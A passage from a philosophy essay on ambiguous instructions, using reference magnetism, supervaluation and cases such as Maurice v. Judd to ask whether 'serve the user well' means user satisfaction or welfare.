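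If "serve" partially denotes both satisfaction and welfare, it doesn't follow that Tom has to achieve both, or that achieving either is enough. Those would be new readings, formed with "and" or "or", and they have already fared badly. Partial denotation adds to the bare claim of indeterminacy only a list of the things the word is indeterminate between. Any useful account of compliance needs that list anyway, so on both views Tom's offer of comedies neither complies with the instruction nor violates it.

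### A fact that nobody can discover

Epistemicists about vagueness, such as Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, believe that even a word like "poor" has an exact boundary. On Williamson's account, the boundary depends on countless details of how people talk. If they had talked slightly differently, it would have shifted slightly and nobody would have noticed, so anyone who guesses it correctly is just lucky. An epistemicist could likewise say that Tom has either complied with the owner's instruction or disobeyed it, and will never know which.

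McGee finds it implausible that our easygoing use of "poor" sorts everybody into two groups, down to the last penny. He imagines Clare, who is a borderline case. God knows exactly how much money Clare has and how every English speaker uses the word, but even this may not settle whether she is poor.

Epistemicism has the advantage of keeping ordinary logic, which lets us say that Clare is either poor or not poor. McGee argues that we can keep that logic even if there is no fact about which she is. On his view, speakers' practices select a family of acceptable interpretations, and an inference is good if it preserves truth on each of them. Each interpretation draws the line somewhere, so "Clare is poor or Clare is not poor" is true on all of them. Demographers can likewise apply ordinary statistics to the population of Canada, even though it isn't completely definite who lives there.

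Epistemicists usually say that use fixes the boundary of "poor" in a way too complicated for anybody to trace. But if satisfaction and welfare fit use equally well, and neither is more natural, then neither use nor naturalness can have fixed on one of them. An epistemicist should therefore deny that the readings tie, and say that one fits slightly better than anyone can detect. This may be true of some instructions. Such a hidden fact gives Tom no guidance, but it affects what the owner can fairly say to him the next day. She can be right that he disobeyed her only if there is such a fact, and even then he couldn't have known that he was disobeying.

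### A basic fact about what she meant

Some philosophers answer Kripke's sceptic by saying that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, which doesn't consist in dispositions, mental images or anything else. If meaning is independent enough of everything else, two owners could be alike in all that they ever said and would have said, and yet one meant satisfaction and the other meant welfare. (Not all primitivists accept such extreme independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.)

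Kripke called this answer desperate because it leaves the supposed state completely mysterious. He also doubted that any finite state of a person could be immune to a deviant interpretation, as this one would have to be. Colin McGinn replies that the sceptic has assumed that facts about meaning must consist in facts of some other kind. Paul Boghossian agrees that Kripke needs an argument against primitive facts and hasn't given one, though he finds such facts plausible only for thoughts, not for words.

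Even if we accept primitive facts about meaning, we need a reason to believe that there is one here. Sider (2011), in *Writing the Book of the World*, describes a reason somebody might give in the case of "plus". If reference were a fundamental relation, the simplest hypothesis would be that it connects our words to reasonably natural things and not to things like quaddition. (Sider doesn't think that reference is fundamental.) But we can't use this reasoning to choose between satisfaction and welfare, because neither hypothesis about the owner is simpler than the other.

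The owner's testimony is more promising. The woman who adds knows straight away that she means addition, without inferring it from her past sums. Crispin Wright has proposed that what people intend depends on their own best judgement about what they intend, and he thinks meaning works similarly. So if the owner says at once, "Their welfare, obviously", that may settle what she meant. (The staff should have counted her answer as part of use in any case.) But she may say she never thought about it. If she then thinks for ten minutes and says "welfare", it is hard to tell whether she is reporting an old intention or forming a new one. A primitivist can accept all this and agree that some instructions are indeterminate.

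### Which acts comply

It does not follow from a tie that Tom may recommend anything he likes. Philosophers who study vagueness often use a method called supervaluation, in which a statement counts as definitely true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise. Applied to an instruction whose readings tie, the method gives three verdicts:

- An act clearly complies if it complies on every surviving reading.
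- An act clearly violates the instruction if it violates it on every surviving reading.
- Otherwise it is unsettled whether the act complies.

Suppose Tom is deciding what to recommend to the student. On her free Saturday, she would most enjoy the film about bicycle repair, and it would also do her the most good, since her brakes don't work. On the night before the exam, she would most enjoy the comedies, but sleep would do her the most good.

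| Recommendation | Satisfaction | Welfare | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Saturday: the bicycle film | Complies | Complies | Clearly complies |
| Exam eve: three hours of comedies | Complies | Violates | Unsettled |
| Exam eve: a short video to help her fall asleep, then nothing | Violates | Complies | Unsettled |
| Exam eve: three hours of a series she hates | Violates | Violates | Clearly violates |

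On the night before the exam, none of these recommendations clearly complies with the instruction. It is still definitely true that Tom must either offer the comedies or help her get to sleep, because each reading requires one of these. But it isn't definitely true that he must offer the comedies, or that he must help her get to sleep. McGee's sentence about Clare works the same way.

Suppose two students have the same tastes and the same exam, and Tom offers comedies to one and sleep to the other. Each recommendation is unsettled on its own, but together they clearly violate the instruction, since he has let down the second student on the satisfaction reading and the first on the welfare reading. Kit Fine, who applied supervaluation to vagueness in the 1970s, called such links between unsettled cases "penumbral connections". The only readings that would excuse Tom are gerrymandered ones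 that switch between satisfaction and welfare from one student to the next, and the naturalness constraint excludes those. So even when naturalness doesn't settle which reading Tom should follow, it counts against following one for the first student and the other for the second.

These verdicts are only as reliable as the list of surviving readings. If the staff had kept the reading on which the best video is the one that loads fastest, the bicycle film would clearly comply only if it also loaded fastest. If they had dropped the welfare reading too early, the comedies would clearly comply.

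### Whether the question is merely verbal

Tom and a colleague may agree about how much the student would enjoy the comedies, how tired she would be and what mark she would get, and still argue about whether the comedies would serve her best. Sider would call their question nonsubstantive, because its answer depends on which of several equally good meanings people happened to choose for one of its words. More exactly, each rival answer is true on some candidate meaning of the word, and no candidate "carves at the joints" better than the others, that is, none is better at picking out real similarities.

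Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, illustrates this with the question "Is the pope a bachelor?" The answer is yes if "bachelor" means an unmarried adult man, and no if it means an unmarried adult man who is eligible for marriage. Both meanings roughly match how we use the word, and neither is more natural. "Was Kant a bachelor?" is substantive, because Kant was a bachelor on both meanings. The answer he would get if "bachelor" meant "fool" doesn't matter, because nobody uses the word in anything like that way.

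Proving that welfare is a little more natural than satisfaction might not make Tom's question substantive, because "serve" is not a theoretical term that people intend to mark a joint in nature. Neither is "Europe", which is why, in Sider's example, even a physically special line running through the Ural mountains would be the wrong sort of division to settle where Europe ends.

A nonsubstantive question can still have a definite answer. Sider's example is a computer screen that measures exactly 15 inches. We could just as well have used "inch" for a slightly different length, and then the screen would not have measured 15 inches. Given how we do use the word, it does, and the order "Cut the board to 15 inches" is clear. So showing that a question is nonsubstantive is not enough to show that readings tie. Sider counts any meaning that people could easily have given a word as a candidate,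 but a reading survives only if it fits the way they do use the word. If a café owner in Leeds sends someone out for a gallon of milk, the American gallon is a candidate in Sider's sense, but someone who buys that amount will bring back about three quarters of a litre too little.

Asking what the instruction requires is not quite the same as asking whether the comedies would serve her best. The first question is about what the owner's words settle. If the readings tie, the correct answer is that her words don't settle whether to offer the comedies, whichever reading we prefer. Tom can therefore know everything about what the instruction requires and still not know what to do.

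What he does may matter a great deal. Sider separates the question people ask from the question they care about. Two scientists who argue about whether there is lithium on Mars may only want to know whether a particular atom is lithium. Tom's colleague may mainly want to know whether the student will fail her exam, and that question is as substantive as any. The choice between the readings also doesn't have to be arbitrary. Sider distinguishes conventional choices, like the length of an inch, from choices that reflect something important about the people who make them, such as their values. The choice between satisfaction and welfare is of the second kind. Carpenters would have managed just as well with a slightly longer inch, but if a service with a million students follows satisfaction, many of those students will be tired in the morning.

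### Ties that make no difference

Some ties have no practical consequences because there is no separating case (a situation in which the candidates require different acts). W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears the speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She translates it as "rabbit", but it might mean undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, which are present wherever a rabbit is. Pointing won't help her, because she can't point at a rabbit without pointing at part of one.

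In *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, Sider (2013) says that he doesn't think reference magnetism, which favours more natural meanings, answers Quine's problem of whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit parts. In his book, he allows that it might help indirectly, by settling what the speakers' word for identity means. Suppose the linguist points at an ear and then at a foot and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer "yes" suggests rabbits, provided that she has translated "same" correctly. If the word instead means "part of the same rabbit as", the answer fits rabbit parts equally well.

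Suppose the speakers tell her, "Bring a gavagai." She can't bring either a rabbit or undetached rabbit parts without bringing the other. If they say "Bring two gavagai," a translator who takes "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts can also translate "two" so that the order calls for parts of two different rabbits. Without that adjustment, one rabbit would be enough, since it has two ears. With it, the same acts comply on both translations, so the two interpretations of the words give a single reading of the instruction, as with the snow and the coal. No such adjustment to the other words is plausible for the owner's instruction, because three hours of comedies and a night's sleep are different things to give a student.

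Other candidates could give different results but seldom do. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* observes that the rival candidates for what "person" refers to mostly coincide, so it usually makes no practical difference which we mean. It does make a difference when somebody steps into a teletransporter that preserves her mental life but not her body. Similarly, "Record the mass of the cannonball" was a perfectly good order in 1700, because no cannonball could be fired at 60% of the speed of light, where rest mass and relativistic mass clearly differ. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that imprecise definitions of theoretical terms usually still settle what the terms refer to, and that we need to refine a term only when its definition doesn't.

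Whether a tie causes trouble can therefore depend on facts that have nothing to do with language. For example, Sider asks whether Mars, which has no exact edge, contains lithium. If there is plenty in its core, the answer is yes wherever we draw the boundary, but if the only lithium is one atom near the edge, the answer depends on where we draw it. Similarly, the owner's instruction could have worked for years if her users had always enjoyed what was good for them.

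## Which kinds of ambiguity naturalness settles and which it leaves

Most ambiguous instructions have nothing to do with satisfaction or welfare. A note on a kitchen table may leave it unclear which pen to clean, which magazines to throw out or whom to obey next week. The naturalness constraint settles some of these cases. In others, neither reading is more natural, or there is nothing to compare because every word means the same on both readings. In a few cases, the constraint favors a reading that looks wrong.

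### Exceptions, dates and disjunctions

A woman going on holiday asks her neighbour to "water the plants". On one contrived reading, this means all her plants except the ones she bought on a Tuesday. If she bought the geranium in the hall on a Tuesday, it is a separating case. She has never discussed shopping days with the neighbour, so everything she has said fits both readings. But the contrived reading requires definitions of buying and Tuesdays as well as plants, so the constraint excludes it and the neighbour waters the geranium. "Lock the door at night" works the same way. A contrived reading is to lock the door until the end of 2029 and leave it open after that. It first differs from the ordinary reading on the night of 1 January 2030, and the constraint excludes it because it adds a date.

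Disjunctive readings are a little harder, because they sometimes fit use better than their rivals do. Sider describes a community whose members don't know the difference between gold and fool's gold. They call both "gold", so the disjunctive meaning "gold or fool's gold" fits their use slightly better than gold alone. He still finds it plausible that their word means gold, especially if they come across fool's gold very rarely. Suppose a merchant there tells her clerk, "Put the gold in the safe." If he leaves a lump of fool's gold on the counter, he has done as she said, although neither of them knows it. This result requires intermediate magnetism, since the word has the more natural meaning even though that meaning fits use slightly worse. Weak magnetism gives the same result only if nobody there has met any fool's gold yet and we ignore what they would say about it.

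The naturalness constraint counts against every exception, even a sensible one, because exceptions make the definition longer. The woman presumably doesn't want her neighbour to water the plastic fern, or the cactus that will rot if it gets wet in January. These exceptions still belong in the definition because they fit use better. She would complain about a rotten cactus, but not about a watered geranium. So the neighbour should ask what she would complain about before he rejects an exception as unnatural.

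### Readings that tie

Naturalness sometimes can't choose between two established senses of a word. Suppose a farmer leaves a note that says "Clean the pen", and there is a blocked fountain pen on his desk and a dirty pigpen in the yard. There is no reason to think that writing tools are a more natural kind than enclosures, or the reverse.

Naturalness doesn't settle which sense of an ambiguous word a speaker means, even when one sense is more natural. Suppose someone says "Bring the light coat", and the wardrobe contains a thin black coat and a thick cream one. Mass is one of Lewis's perfectly natural properties and being pale is far less natural, so naturalness seems to favour the thin black coat. But English speakers use "light" for colour as well as weight, and an interpretation of English without the colour sense would make nonsense of what they say about paint. Naturalness helps to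 decide what words mean in a language, but once both senses of "light" are in the language, it doesn't determine which one a speaker is using on a particular occasion.

**Nested kinds.** A hotel owner points at a guest's beagle and tells the porter, "Keep those out of the dining room." She might mean beagles, dogs or animals. A poodle would be allowed in under the first reading but not the second, and a cat under the second but not the third. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, after the Latin for "as", because it is unclear whether she is pointing at the beagle as a beagle, as a dog or as an animal.

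The problem is best known as a difficulty for causal theories of reference. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) explains that on such theories, people fix what a term like "tiger" refers to in an initial dubbing, and probably also in later "groundings". Other speakers borrow the reference from them, and can do so even if all their own beliefs about tigers are false. But anyone who points at a tiger to name its kind is also pointing at a mammal and an animal, so we can't tell from the causal link alone which kind she has named. Sider mentions that we could take eligibility to be a causal relation to speakers instead of naturalness. That wouldn't help the porter, because the beagle that caused the owner's remark belongs to all three kinds.

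Naturalness excludes some readings, such as "beagles and teaspoons", but it is less clear how it ranks the three that remain. If we define a dog as an animal with certain further features, and a beagle as a dog with further features, "animal" has the shortest definition. By the reasoning that excluded the dated reading, the owner would then mean animals, and the porter would have to keep out the guests too, since human beings are animals.

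That result depends on defining the kinds from the top down. In a vocabulary with short names for particular breeds, "beagle" might be easy to define and "animal" hard. Natural properties are also thought to mark real similarities, and beagles resemble one another more closely than dogs in general do. So ease of definition from the top down favours the widest kind, similarity favours the narrowest, and neither favours dogs, which is probably what the owner meant. The porter could have worked that out if he had seen her point at a few more examples.

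**Total or average.** A club secretary has to "choose the outing that our members will enjoy most". Forty members would go to the seaside, and each would get 5 points of enjoyment on a scale from 0 to 10. Only ten would fit on the boat trip, but each would get 9 points.

| Outing | Members | Enjoyment each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 40 | 5 | 200 | 5 |
| Boat trip | 10 | 9 | 90 | 9 |

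The seaside has the higher total and the boat trip has the higher average, but the two readings are equally natural, or nearly so. An average can be defined as a total divided by a number of people, which makes the total seem simpler, but we could also treat averages as basic and define a total as an average multiplied by a number of people. Even if there is one privileged vocabulary, and it contains adding but not averaging, the total's definition is shorter by only one division. It would be strange for that to decide where forty people spend their Saturday. The difference was much larger for "water the plants", where the Tuesday reading needed a calendar and a shop in its definition.

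**Now or in the long run.** "Plant the tree that will give the most shade," says the owner of a bare garden. A willow would give more shade over the next five years, and an oak would give more over the next hundred. These readings differ only in a number, and neither number is more natural than the other. It is tempting to say that the most natural period is one that needs no number, such as "now" or "ever". For "now", the gardener should buy the largest tree that will fit on a lorry. For "ever", he should plant for the owner's great-grandchildren. She may well have been thinking of something between the two, like the rest of her life. (Satisfaction and welfare often come apart in this way too.)

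**Nearby cut-off points.** A photographer tells a teacher to "send the tall children to the back row". The line between tall and not tall might be at 150 centimetres or at 151, and a child of 150.5 centimetres would go to the back row only under the first reading. If 150 looks more natural, that is because we are measuring in centimetres. In feet and inches, the nearby round number is 5 feet, or 152.4 centimetres.

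Schwarz points out that epistemicism, which gives vague words exact boundaries, is a form of magnetism. But for most vague words, naturalness can't make one exact boundary more magnetic than its neighbours, because no cut-off marks a real difference. Children of 150 centimetres, for example, are no more alike than children of 151. Some instructions do have a natural cut-off, such as "Bring the plants in when it gets cold enough for ice", because water freezes at 0°C but not at 3°C.

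### When every word means the same on both readings

Some ambiguities have nothing to do with the meaning of any single word. Suppose a student's landlady tells him to "throw out the old books and magazines". If "old" describes only the books, he should throw out this week's magazine. If it describes the magazines as well, he should keep it. The words "old", "book" and "magazine" mean the same on both readings, and only the grouping differs:

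(old and a book) or a magazine

old and (a book or a magazine)

The constraint doesn't settle this ambiguity. As Rohan Sud defines reference magnetism in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, an interpretation is eligible to the extent that it gives natural meanings to the "primitive vocabulary", the words that aren't built out of other words. Two readings that give all these words the same meanings are therefore equally eligible. Measuring the naturalness of whole phrases as well wouldn't help, because each of these phrases contains one "and" and one "or", so they come out equal.

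The order of "every" and "a" causes a similar ambiguity. A museum has three guards and three doors, and the rule is "Every guard must watch a door". This could mean that each guard must watch some door or other, or that there is one door that all of them must watch. In logical notation:

1. ∀x (x is a guard → ∃y (y is a door ∧ x watches y))
2. ∃y (y is a door ∧ ∀x (x is a guard → x watches y))

Here ∀ means "every", ∃ means "some", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". Guards who each watch a different door comply with the first reading but violate the second, while guards who all watch the front door comply with both.

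Both formulas contain exactly the same symbols in a different order, so the readings would tie if we counted symbols. They would still tie in another vocabulary, as long as we translated both formulas symbol by symbol.

A third example is "Obey the director". The director is Ms Okafor when the staff receive this order, but on Friday the board replaces her with Mr Lind. On Monday Ms Okafor phones the staff and tells them to lock the gates. They should do so if the order referred to Ms Okafor herself, but not if it referred to whoever holds the post. The word "director" has the same meaning on both readings.

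The post reading keeps the same rule throughout and doesn't mention Friday, Ms Okafor or Mr Lind. It may look gerrymandered because the staff obey one person up to Friday and another afterwards, and the dated reading of the video service's instruction also changes what the staff should do at a certain moment. But in the post reading, the change comes from the board, not the rule. The person reading is just as simple. The constraint excludes "Ms Okafor until Easter, and then whoever holds the post", but it leaves the two readings that somebody might have had in mind.

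This ambiguity may lie in the words after all. Sider notes that where we find candidate meanings depends on our theory of meaning. On his theory of persistence, for example, the unsettled question about personal identity is about how tenses such as "was" and "will" work when we talk about persons, not about the noun "person". Somebody could similarly say that "the director" contains an unspoken reference to a time, either when somebody gives the order or when somebody obeys it. The ambiguity would then belong to the vocabulary, and the constraint could compare the two candidates. But neither time seems more natural than the other, so the readings would tie.

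### Whether logical words have natural meanings

The examples with "every", "a", "and" and "or" may suggest that the constraint needs to cover logical words as well as words for properties. Sider thinks it does. On his view, we can ask whether "and", "not" and "there is" mark real divisions in the world, just as we can with "charge".

His argument applies Kripke's puzzle to a logical word. Suppose a caretaker has always obeyed the order "Switch off every light", but has never worked in a building with more than fifty lights. Perhaps by "every" he means *every one, if there are fewer than 57, and otherwise any five*. He has never used "every" in a way that conflicts with this, and he means the ordinary thing by "light". If he now works in a school with sixty lights, he could obey the order on this reading by switching off any five and leaving the other fifty-five on. Sider would exclude this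 reading because the ordinary meaning of "every" is more natural.

Gabriele Contessa doubts this, because he can't see what in the world could act as a magnet for "exist" or "or". Sider replies that people can believe in objective structure without accepting a particular list of the notions that belong to it, and that he argues separately for including logical ones. Sud mentions two ways to exclude the deviant "every" without ranking it by naturalness. We could appeal to what speakers would say if they were perfectly rational and able to utter any sentence, or say that some patterns of *action* are more natural than others. On the second view, switching off all the lights, unlike switching off five, counts as going on in the same way.

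Sud believes that logical words have more or less natural meanings, and he offers two formal results in support. The first shows, given a weak assumption about the limits of what a language can express, that even if predicates had natural meanings, the quantifier (the word for "there is") would still be radically indeterminate. The second shows, under a slightly stronger assumption, that the predicates would be radically indeterminate too. If he is right, anyone who believes in reference magnetism needs logical words to have natural meanings even to fix what a word like "dog" refers to. But his rival interpretations give every whole sentence the same content as the intended one does, so, like the exchange of snow and coal, they make no difference to which acts comply with an instruction. Only Sider's argument bears on what the caretaker has to do.

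Accepting natural logical meanings would also help when a logical word has two candidate meanings. Suppose an invitation says "Bring cake or wine", and a guest brings both. He complies if "or" is inclusive but not if it is exclusive. If inclusive "or" is a basic logical word, the inclusive reading needs one connective, and the exclusive one, "(cake or wine) and not (cake and wine)", needs four. If exclusive "or" is basic, the exclusive reading needs one and the inclusive one needs three. So if the world's structure includes only one of these meanings, the constraint can settle whether the guest complied, though the host is unlikely to care about that structure.

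Naturalness may also bear on whom "everybody" covers. Williams has pointed out that an interpretation can give every predicate its ordinary meaning and still go wrong by restricting what "everything" ranges over. Sud asks whether a believer in magnetism can object that the restriction is gerrymandered, and leaves the question open. If naturalness does apply to restrictions, then "Check that everybody has left" can't mean everybody except people called Keith. But the most natural restriction would be none at all, and the caretaker would then have to check that all of humanity had left. Use excludes that reading. He may still have to choose between everybody in the building and everybody on the staff, since neither restriction looks gerrymandered.

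None of this helps with the guards. Both readings of their rule use the same "every" and the same "a", so the naturalness of those words' meanings can't decide between them. Sud's formal language has a device for building complex properties, such as *watching a door* or *being watched by every guard*, but comparing the naturalness of those doesn't help either. The quantifier inside the complex property on one reading is outside it on the other, so the totals are the same. The old magazines and Ms Okafor aren't helped by any of this either.

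### Categories that cut across each other

The zoological category of fish partly overlaps with the everyday category of animals that live in the sea. Herring belong to both, trout only to the first and whales only to the second. When a scientific category and an everyday one partly overlap, naturalness seems to favour the scientific one. Two American courts had to choose between such categories, and both chose the everyday one.

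The first case was about whale oil. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, the law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in New York, and set a penalty of $25 a barrel for failing to comply. Samuel Judd had bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and James Maurice, an inspector, sought the penalty. Judd's witness Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers cited scripture and presented evidence that people commonly took "fish oil" to include whale oil. The jury deliberated for fifteen minutes and found for Maurice.

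Judd asked for a new trial. Before the judge ruled, the legislature passed a new law that covered only fish *liver* oil. The judge took the change to confirm that the old law had covered whale oil, and denied the request.

Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020), in *On Whales and Fish*, compare this with *Nix v. Hedden*, an 1893 US Supreme Court case. Hedden had collected duty on imported tomatoes under a tariff on vegetables. The merchants wanted their money back, arguing that tomatoes are fruit and fruit was free of duty. Everybody agreed that botanists class tomatoes as fruits, but the court found for Hedden because people who buy and sell food call tomatoes vegetables and eat them with the main part of dinner, not as dessert.

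If naturalness had decided these cases, Judd and the tomato merchants would probably have won. A botanist can define a fruit as the part of a plant that develops from the flower and holds the seeds. The court's idea of a vegetable involves kitchen gardens, soup and the order of courses at an American dinner.

It doesn't follow that the naturalness constraint is false, because on weak magnetism it applies only when the candidates fit use equally well, and in a grocer's shop they don't. Phillips, in *Cetacean semantics*, imagines a supermarket manager who announces half price on all vegetables and then refuses to apply it to cucumbers, aubergines or peppers. His customers would lose patience with him, which is good evidence that the everyday sense fits better. *Nix v. Hedden* is a problem only for a version of magnetism strong enough to let botany outweigh a whole country's everyday usage.

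*Maurice v. Judd* is less straightforward, because "fish" had more than two uses. The judge asked the jury to consider how merchants used "fish oil" and then how people in general used "fish". Phillips thinks these give different results. Merchants never sold whale oil as fish oil, and one said that the two were as different as molasses and sugar, so the jury was wrong if the law used the merchants' sense. But most people at the time called whales fish, so the jury was right in the ordinary sense. The dispute was verbal, though $75 was at stake. On both approaches, Phillips says, the court had to decide what the law meant by its words, not whether whales really are fish.

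William Whewell, a philosopher of science writing in 1840, would have sided with Maurice. He thought that we may call whales fish when we discuss catching them, though not when we discuss their anatomy. He added that an intelligent judge would immediately reject the plea that laws about fish don't apply to whales.

### When the scientific category is the right one

Everyday use shouldn't always decide how an instruction is read. The clerk's lump of fool's gold is one example, and Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña give a more serious one. Doctors applying the usual tests of their day pronounced some people dead who had only had a temporary cardiac arrest or a severe attack of catalepsy. The doctors were wrong, because people have always used "dead" for the real, irreversible condition, whatever that turns out to be, and we change our tests as we learn more about it. An undertaker ordered to "Bury the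 dead" violates the order if he buries somebody who could have been revived, even if every doctor in the town had agreed that she was dead.

Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña call our use of "dead" *strict* and our use of "fruit" *tolerant*. A strict word has one legitimate use, which aims at the real nature of something. A tolerant word can have legitimate scientific and everyday uses over roughly the same range. They think "fish" in 1818 resembled both. Calling whales fish was well established, but the zoologists' use was beginning to replace it. That is why the verdict seems partly right and partly wrong, and they don't try to say which it was.

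This distinction explains why naturalness gives the right answer for "dead" and the wrong one for "fruit", but it does so by appealing to speakers. According to Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, whether a word is strict depends largely on what its users collectively intend, and these intentions depend on their interests. People have a strong interest in not being buried while still alive, whereas very little goes wrong if a botanist calls a tomato a vegetable at dinner. This fits Chalmers's view that naturalness gets its role from speakers' judgements.

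Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña also discuss a case, taken from Henry Jackman, in which the two categories seem to fit use equally well, so that even weak magnetism has to favour one. On a remote island, all the birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves". One day an islander sees an aeroplane in the sky. She naturally calls it an ave, and when it lands she concludes that not all aves are alive. But if she had first seen the plane on the ground, she would just as naturally have said that it wasn't an ave, and when it took off she would have concluded that aves aren't the only things that fly. In neither case would the islanders think that they had changed what they meant by "ave".

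Suppose the islanders have an old rule, "Ring the bell when an ave comes." Before the first plane arrives, *bird* and *flying thing* fit what they have said equally well. *Bird* is presumably more natural, so weak magnetism implies that the bell-ringer should ignore the plane. But if the plane first appears in the air, the islanders will all expect to hear the bell. A defender of the constraint has to say that they all misunderstood their own word, or that its meaning changed when the plane appeared without anybody noticing. Jackman more plausibly holds that the old use of "ave" didn't settle whether planes were included, and that the islanders settled it when they encountered one.

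We have assumed so far that science supplies the more natural category, but John Dupré doubts this for fish. He argues in the MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* that neither "whale" nor "fish" is really a scientific term. Fish are supposed to be cold-blooded and to breathe through gills, but some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only 10 per cent of its oxygen through its gills. He doubts that the lungfish's descendants would stop being fish if they lost their gills.

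*Promiscuous Realism* quotes Dupré's general view that there are any number of legitimate, "objectively grounded" ways to sort things into kinds, and that these often cut across one another. He can still reject *green until 2030, then blue*, because not every classification is objectively grounded. But if a fishmonger's categories and a zoologist's are both objectively grounded, and neither set is more natural, then naturalness never favoured Judd, and *Maurice v. Judd* counts as a tie.

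### The kinds compared

| Kind of ambiguity | Instruction | Separating case | What the constraint does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary exception | "Water the plants." | A geranium from a Tuesday shopping trip | Settles it: water the geranium |
| Arbitrary date | "Lock the door at night." | The night of 1 January 2030 | Settles it: lock the door |
| Disjunction | "Put the gold in the safe." | A lump of fool's gold | Settles it, if naturalness can outweigh a little use: leave the lump out |
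| Two established senses | "Clean the pen." | A blocked fountain pen and a dirty pigpen | Leaves both senses |
| Nested kinds | "Keep those out of the dining room." | A poodle or a cat, when the owner pointed at a beagle | Leaves beagles, dogs and animals |
| Total or average | "Choose the outing that our members will enjoy most." | 40 people at 5 points each, or 10 people at 9 | Leaves both, or favours the total very slightly |
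| Now or in the long run | "Plant the tree that will give the most shade." | A willow or an oak | Leaves both |
| Nearby cut-off points | "Send the tall children to the back row." | A child of 150.5 centimetres | Leaves many cut-offs |
| Grammatical attachment | "Throw out the old books and magazines." | This week's magazine | Does not apply: the words mean the same |
| Order of "every" and "a" | "Every guard must watch a door." | Three guards at three different doors | Does not apply: the words mean the same |
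| Person or post | "Obey the director." | A phone call from Ms Okafor after the board has replaced her | Does not apply, or leaves both |
| Inclusive or exclusive "or" | "Bring cake or wine." | A guest with both | Settles it only if one meaning of "or" is more natural |
| Categories that cut across each other | "Take half off all vegetables." | A cucumber | Favours the botanist's category, perhaps wrongly, unless use decides first |

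## User satisfaction or user welfare

The owner of the video service has opened a help desk where users can write in about anything, from technical faults to personal problems. Her instruction to the staff is "Serve the user well." Nadia writes that she walked out of her sister's wedding after a quarrel about the seating plan, and asks whether she was right to leave. Tom could tell her that she was, which is what she hopes to hear, or he could tell her that her sister is probably miserable too and that a phone call will be easier this week than next year.

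Which reply complies depends on how he takes the instruction:

- On the *satisfaction* reading, a reply complies if no other reply he could send would leave the user more pleased with the service at the time.
- On the *welfare* reading, a reply complies if no other reply he could send would make the user's life go better for her.

("Well" asks for less than "best", so a more careful version would accept any reply that comes close enough. The same allowance applies to both readings, so we can ignore it.)

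People use the phrase both ways. A diner who says that the waiter served her well means that she had a pleasant evening, even if he brought her more dessert than was good for her. People also say that a teacher's advice served them well when it did them good, even if they hated it at the time. The owner has praised Tom both for delighting users and for helping them, but until Nadia wrote in, the users he delighted were nearly always the ones he helped. Suppose, then, that both readings fit the way the phrase is used equally well.

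### The case for each reading

Neither reading is gerrymandered, since neither mentions a date, makes an exception for anybody, or changes its standard from one letter to the next. But one might still be more natural than the other.

The case for satisfaction is that it is a single state of mind, which a person is in at a particular moment and which presumably has a fairly compact basis in the brain. Whether Tom's reply makes Nadia's life go better depends on everything that happens to her afterwards, and on what would have happened if he had written something else. A definition of welfare has to cover all of that. (Anyone who argues this way should stick to satisfaction as the user feels it. If reported satisfaction counts too, the definition needs an "or", because polite people give five stars to replies that annoyed them.)

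The case for welfare is that satisfaction is narrow. Nadia's satisfaction includes only the good feelings she has about a help desk while she uses it. If a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, then her welfare is just her pleasure, and defining her satisfaction requires also specifying what the pleasure is about and when she feels it. These restrictions are sensible, but they make the definition longer. Welfare also applies more widely, since a baby or a dog can do well or badly without being pleased with any service.

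The argument for welfare depends on the assumption that welfare consists of pleasure. If it consists of knowledge, friendship, achievement and several other things, its definition has to list them all, and satisfaction may be the more natural of the two. So the staff can't rank the two readings until they know what welfare is.

### What makes a life go well

Derek Parfit sorted theories of what makes a life go well into three groups in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists believe a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Desire theorists believe it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants or, in a common variant, what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Objective list theorists believe certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

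Three more letters show how far these theories can come apart:

- Ana wants to see the police file on her late father more than she wants anything else. Its contents will upset her for the rest of her life. If she knew what was in it, she would rather not have looked. (This is an odd sort of preference, since nobody is ever in a position to act on it.)
- Ben wants help with a plan to count the blades of grass on every lawn in the county. He enjoys counting grass, and he knows what else he could do with his time. John Rawls invented a man with this hobby in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).
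- Chloe wants advice on finishing an opera. It will make her miserable for years, and the first night won't make up for it. She knows this and still wants to finish.

| Would helping make the user's life go better? | Pleasure | Actual desires | Informed desires | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and the file | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben and the grass | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chloe and the opera | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

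The last column assumes a list of knowledge, friendship and achievement, and assumes that the number of blades of grass in the county is not worth knowing. No two columns are the same, so "make the user's life go better" has at least four readings.

None of the four looks gerrymandered. Pleasure is a kind of feeling, although the pleasure of a hot bath is not much like the pleasure of winning an argument. Getting what one wants is the same relation whether one wants soup or world peace. The informed version is longer, but it adds the same clause, "if she knew the facts", for everybody. The objective list comes closest to looking gerrymandered, and critics often complain that its items have nothing in common. But health also consists of many different things, including a sound heart, lungs and liver, and nobody thinks that "healthy" is like "grue". Some defenders of the list say that its items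 belong together because each develops a natural human capacity.

So even if the staff could show that some kind of welfare is more natural than satisfaction, they might still not know whether to help Ana.

### Where satisfaction and welfare overlap

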